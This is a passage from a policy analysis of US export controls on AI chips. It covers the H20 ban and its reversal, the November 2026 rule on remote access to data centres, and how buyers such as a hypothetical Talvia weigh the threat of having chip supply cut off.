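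Many more chips got through despite the controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, cites SemiAnalysis data indicating that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If they were all H100s drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.1 million chips. Other Chinese companies rented chips in South-East Asia, a practice BIS did not restrict until November 2026.

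### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, which the company had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and purchase commitments, because few customers outside China wanted such a slow chip. It also lost $2.5 billion of sales that quarter. The H20s already in China kept working. Chinese companies had expected the ban and had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year.

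The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the change to talks on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China, which produces most of the world's supply, had restricted exports that spring. It therefore got the ban lifted by withholding metals the United States needed, without changing how it used AI chips.

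In August President Trump said the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. In December he offered China the much stronger H200 for a 25% share. The H200 can do as many operations a second as the H100 and has more memory, and the United States had refused to sell China the H100 since 2022. The rule that followed in January 2026 caps shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

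Critics thought charging for licences undermined the reason for having them. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, asked whether the government would next let Lockheed Martin sell F-35 fighters to China for a 15% commission. If a government will lift a restriction for a fee, a buyer may conclude that it can pay instead of changing its behaviour.

Nvidia's chip sales to China did not recover after the reversal. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing fears of a hidden off switch, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began. Chinese customs officers reportedly turned H200s away in January 2026, before Beijing let selected companies order some. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share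 of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Beijing already wanted companies to switch to Chinese chips, so the ban probably sped up a change that had begun without it.

### How a reversal weakens the next threat

Under the slow-ageing estimates, a one-in-ten chance of permanently losing its 60,000 undelivered chips costs Talvia about $250 million, more than the $186 million the embargoed tenant pays in extra rent each year.

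If Talvia expects the cut-off to last only three months, as the H20 ban did, it would lose at most three months' rent on all 60,000 chips, or about $305 million. At a one-in-ten chance of a cut-off, the expected loss is about $30 million, so the tenant is well worth keeping.

Talvia will probably be unsure whether a cut-off would be permanent or quickly reversed. On these figures, the threat outweighs a year of extra rent only if Talvia thinks a cut-off has at least a 70% chance of being permanent. If Talvia sees more than a 30% chance of a quick reversal, the threat fails, even if Talvia is certain that the United States would impose the cut-off.

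The H20 case mainly shows, though, that Washington may back down when the buyer can retaliate. Talvia lacks China's control over rare earths, so it should not expect the same treatment.

Small buyers have seen a different kind of reversal. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and never enforced it. Eighteen months later it imposed licensing on five of the countries concerned. A developer who began building a data centre in Malaysia in mid-2025 could have faced both policies before finishing it. This gives such buyers an incentive to buy as many chips as they can while the rules are loose.

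### What G42 gave up for American chips

The clearest case of a buyer changing its behaviour is G42, the company behind the planned campus in Abu Dhabi. The 2023 rule also required licences for advanced chips going to the UAE. American officials worried about G42's links with China, which included Huawei equipment and investments in Chinese companies. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. Within months it had also sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42.

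The United States got this result without terminating anything. Officials could grant or refuse licences, and G42 wanted far more chips than it had. The Microsoft investment was also an incentive, so access to chips may not fully explain the result. G42 did not get approval to buy a large number of advanced chips itself until November 2025.

### What the UAE's standing permission changes

In July 2026 BIS gave up much of this control for the UAE by letting approved users, including G42, receive advanced chips without individual licences.

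Under individual licensing, an exporter must tell BIS how many chips it wants to send, where they will go and who will use them. If officials have doubts, they can ask questions, add conditions or leave the application unanswered. Delay alone stops the shipment, without anyone having to accuse the buyer of anything. If Talvia received its 60,000 chips in eight quarterly batches, officials would have eight chances to stop a shipment this way.

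Under a standing permission, chip shipments continue unless BIS withdraws the permission. The UAE would probably see a withdrawal as a public break, so officials may hesitate to take that step over a suspicion that would easily have justified a month's delay. While they gather evidence, the buyer can keep taking deliveries.

The permission does have advantages for enforcement. Losing it would hurt a buyer more than being refused one licence, and having it gives the buyer some assurance that good behaviour will bring a steady supply. Licensing offers little such assurance when BIS is slow, and in 2025 it reportedly had thousands of applications waiting.

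End-use rules still apply, so under the rule BIS issued in November, G42 would need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

### The November 2026 rule

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A buyer trying to predict the next rule now has to watch more than one office.

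#### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that unauthorised users will get them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also gives foreign chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip designed in one of the affected countries is free of US controls, which makes it harder for these countries to avoid the licence requirement by designing their own chips.

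#### The threshold

The other main requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A total TPP of 12,000,000 is therefore equal to about 758 H100s.

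| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | About 2,400 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| GB300 (one GPU) | About 60,000 | About 200 |

Fewer than three full GB300 racks would reach the threshold. Renting 760 H100s, which is enough to reach it, costs about $15.5 million a year at $2.74 per chip-hour and 85% use, and many medium-sized companies could afford that. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have been 2.7 times the threshold, and the 25,000 H100s used by Talvia's tenant are 33 times the threshold.

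Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies to separate data centres if they share work over a network and operate as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. That would be enough to serve many customers with a finished model, but training a large one would be awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

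#### Control over chips already installed

An operator that starts renting installed chips to Chinese companies above the threshold also needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Under US law, the change of use counts as a new transfer, although the chips have not moved.

The deadline for data centres already over the threshold is 17 February 2027. The penalty for carrying on without a licence is "future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case and has not promised to approve those that meet a published list of conditions.

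The rule therefore uses future supply to govern chips that buyers already have. American officials cannot enter a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state with many of the country's largest sites, and remove a Chinese tenant, but they can withhold the operator's next delivery unless it evicts the tenant. This gives an operator that plans to double its capacity a strong reason to comply, but matters much less to one whose building is full and that wants no more American equipment.

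It is uncertain whether earlier data-centre projects with Chinese customers were lawful. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" on this point. An operator with such projects may worry that applying for a licence will draw attention to them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has also put pressure on host governments by threatening to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Even if Talvia's police kept an American recall team out of the data centre, the United States could still restrict imports from Talvia.

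### What happened in the first weeks

The harm began before any deliveries were missed. On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell as much as 19.35% during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that investors and lenders began to reassess the risks of data-centre projects in Johor. Malaysia had attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the value of a half-built data centre lies in chips that have yet to arrive, so a threat to their supply can reduce its value at once.

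#### Nvidia's halt

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers about the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Brazil was not on the reported list. It was unclear whether the halt was a temporary pause while the companies worked out how to comply. Nvidia does not appear to have announced a restart by 5 December.

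The halt went further than the law required. The rule requires a licence for sales to these countries but does not ban them, and it conditionally allows 30 days for shipments already on their way. Nvidia may have preferred a pause to the risk of a violation. As a result, a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers could lose its delivery along with the data centres whose behaviour the rule was meant to change.

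Sellers of Nvidia chips were also stricter than the rule required. Nvidia had said it would not supply cloud companies that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after the rule took effect, sellers told cloud companies they would supply nothing if any of the new capacity went to Chinese firms. These sellers want to keep their own supply from Nvidia, so they passed the threat on to their customers without BIS having to contact each data centre.

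#### Megaspeed loses a landlord

BIS imposed a harsher penalty on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and that American officials suspect of passing chips to China. On 23 November it announced that it was adding to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including Megaspeed and its Malaysian unit Speedmatrix. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

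Speedmatrix was renting 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from the data-centre company DayOne, enough for nearly 13,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts a chip. In late November DayOne told its lenders that it was ending the contracts, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters could not immediately verify (Coglianese, 2026, *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs*). DayOne was the latest of several landlords to distance itself from Megaspeed and had paused its plans to go public, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026, *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*).

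If DayOne carries this out, the United States will have come close to stopping installed chips without recalling them. Speedmatrix would keep its machines but could not run them until it found another landlord with enough power and cooling. The pressure works because DayOne has other tenants and lenders to protect. A government that owned both the building and the chips would have no landlord to pressure, so this approach would have less effect on Talvia.

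#### Malaysia cooperates, up to a point

Malaysia's government complied quickly. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators on 18 November to follow the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), which puts investment in the sector at nearly $100 billion since 2021. He also asked Washington to clarify the rule and promised to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia was also investigating alleged re-exports of chips. Once the blacklist came out, the government urged operators to cut ties with all seven companies, according to Goh's *US AI chip blacklist* (2026).

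By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This could lead to a dispute, because the rule also covers Chinese-owned data centres that use American chips.

In early December it was too soon to tell how many operators would evict their Chinese customers, apply for licences or do neither. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. It thought Chinese developers might move training of new models back to China and keep running finished ones abroad.

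### What a cut-off costs the United States

The cost in lost sales depends on whether other buyers want the chips. Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars after the H20 ban because it had designed that chip for a single market. The B300s on order for South-East Asia are easier to sell elsewhere. Stan reports that thousands went up for sale after the November rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. Asian data centres also began seeking American customers, and B300 rents fell by about 7% in a month.

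American AI companies gain from lower rents, and Nvidia can sell the withheld chips elsewhere as long as demand exceeds supply. A cut-off during a shortage therefore costs the supplier little, so a buyer should take the threat more seriously then. If supply exceeded demand, a cut-off would leave American companies with unsold stock, and they would lobby harder against it.

Resentment among friendly governments is harder to estimate. When the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected that some EU members would face limits, and argued that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's security interest. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in February 2025 that the rule would push countries in the restricted group, including Switzerland, Poland and the UAE, to look elsewhere for AI equipment. Microsoft had a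 commercial interest in selling cloud services in those countries, but the Trump administration accepted much the same argument when it dropped the rule.

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, defended the November rule as a way "to close off indirect access", pointing to smuggling through South-East Asia and remote rentals. The evidence of smuggling supports his concern. But requiring licences for whole countries penalises buyers who had nothing to do with smuggling or remote rentals, and they have the strongest reason to feel mistreated.

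China may retaliate as well. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). After the H20 episode, American officials have to take that warning seriously. A dispute with Talvia over a Chinese tenant could draw in China, which can hurt American companies far more than Talvia can.

Buyers can also respond by trying to become independent, but so far they have few good ways to do it. Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's abroad, so a buyer that resents a cut-off may change its purchases only several years later. This delay makes cut-offs tempting to a US administration that will have left office by then.

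### Would automatic triggers help?

Congress could make the threat of a cut-off less dependent on politics in Washington by listing in law the breaches that automatically end chip exports, as Section 129 does for nuclear trade. The president would then no longer have to decide to punish a friendly country, and lobbyists would have less time to prevent the cut-off. A buyer could also know in advance which acts would end its supply.

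The record of automatic penalties is mixed. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 barred most American aid and arms sales to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. While the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this until 1989, despite growing evidence of a bomb programme. In October 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, Bush did not certify it, and the cut-off took effect.

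Pakistan kept the 40 American F-16 fighters it already had. The United States withheld another 28, although Pakistan had paid about $658 million towards its order. Pakistan continued its weapons programme and tested bombs in 1998. The law therefore constrained the president only once he no longer wanted an exception, and the cut-off came too late to prevent the bomb.

The 1998 nuclear tests by India and Pakistan triggered another round of automatic sanctions. They came quickly, but Congress soon weakened them. President Clinton imposed the sanctions on India within two days of its first test. In July, Congress exempted credit for food exports because American wheat growers stood to lose sales to Pakistan. In October, it let the president waive many of the other sanctions for a year.

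Automatic penalties are harder to apply to chips than to nuclear tests, which seismometers can detect from other continents. To show that a Chinese company used 800 H100s in Talvia rather than 700, someone has to read the operator's records and trace the customer's ownership. An official would have to make that finding, and could delay it for the same political reasons that delayed the finding on Pakistan. A strict automatic penalty could also punish an honest operator whose customer had misrepresented its ownership.

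BIS's present rules are at the other extreme. The 12,000,000-unit threshold is precise, but it determines only who needs a licence. BIS has discretion over whether to grant one and what to do to an operator that goes ahead without it. Officials can therefore fit the penalty to the breach, but they can also add unrelated demands, such as investment in the United States, and buyers know this.

A partly automatic system might work better. If inspectors found that Talvia had exceeded the threshold without a licence, deliveries could stop automatically for 90 days. BIS would then have to publish its reasons for continuing or ending the cut-off. Officials would tolerate a cut-off that short even against a friendly country, and they would still have discretion over a longer, more damaging one.

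### The promise to resume supply

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only when it comes with an assurance. A gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" must also convince the other person that he will not shoot if they stop. A chip buyer will likewise compare its chances of receiving chips if it complies and if it does not.

Suppose Talvia's tenant would pay $930 million in extra rent over five years. The 60,000 chips still to come are worth about $2.5 billion, so evicting the tenant makes financial sense only if it raises Talvia's chance of getting those chips by at least 37 percentage points. If Talvia has a 90% chance when it complies and a 30% chance when it refuses, it should evict. If complying gives it only a 50% chance, it should keep the tenant, even though its chance when it refuses is still 30%.

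The United States can shrink this gap by making supply more likely for buyers that don't comply or less likely for those that do. It raised the chance for a buyer that had not complied when it let China buy the H20 again without any change in how China used AI chips. Nvidia's halt in November lowered the chance for buyers that had done nothing wrong. Although the first looks weak and the second tough, both make compliance less worthwhile.

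BIS could make its promise believable by publishing the conditions for a licence, deciding on applications within a fixed time, and letting deliveries resume once an auditor confirms that an operator meets the conditions. The first large test will come around 17 February 2027, when landlords such as DayOne will see whether operators that gave up their Chinese customers receive new Nvidia servers sooner than those that kept them.
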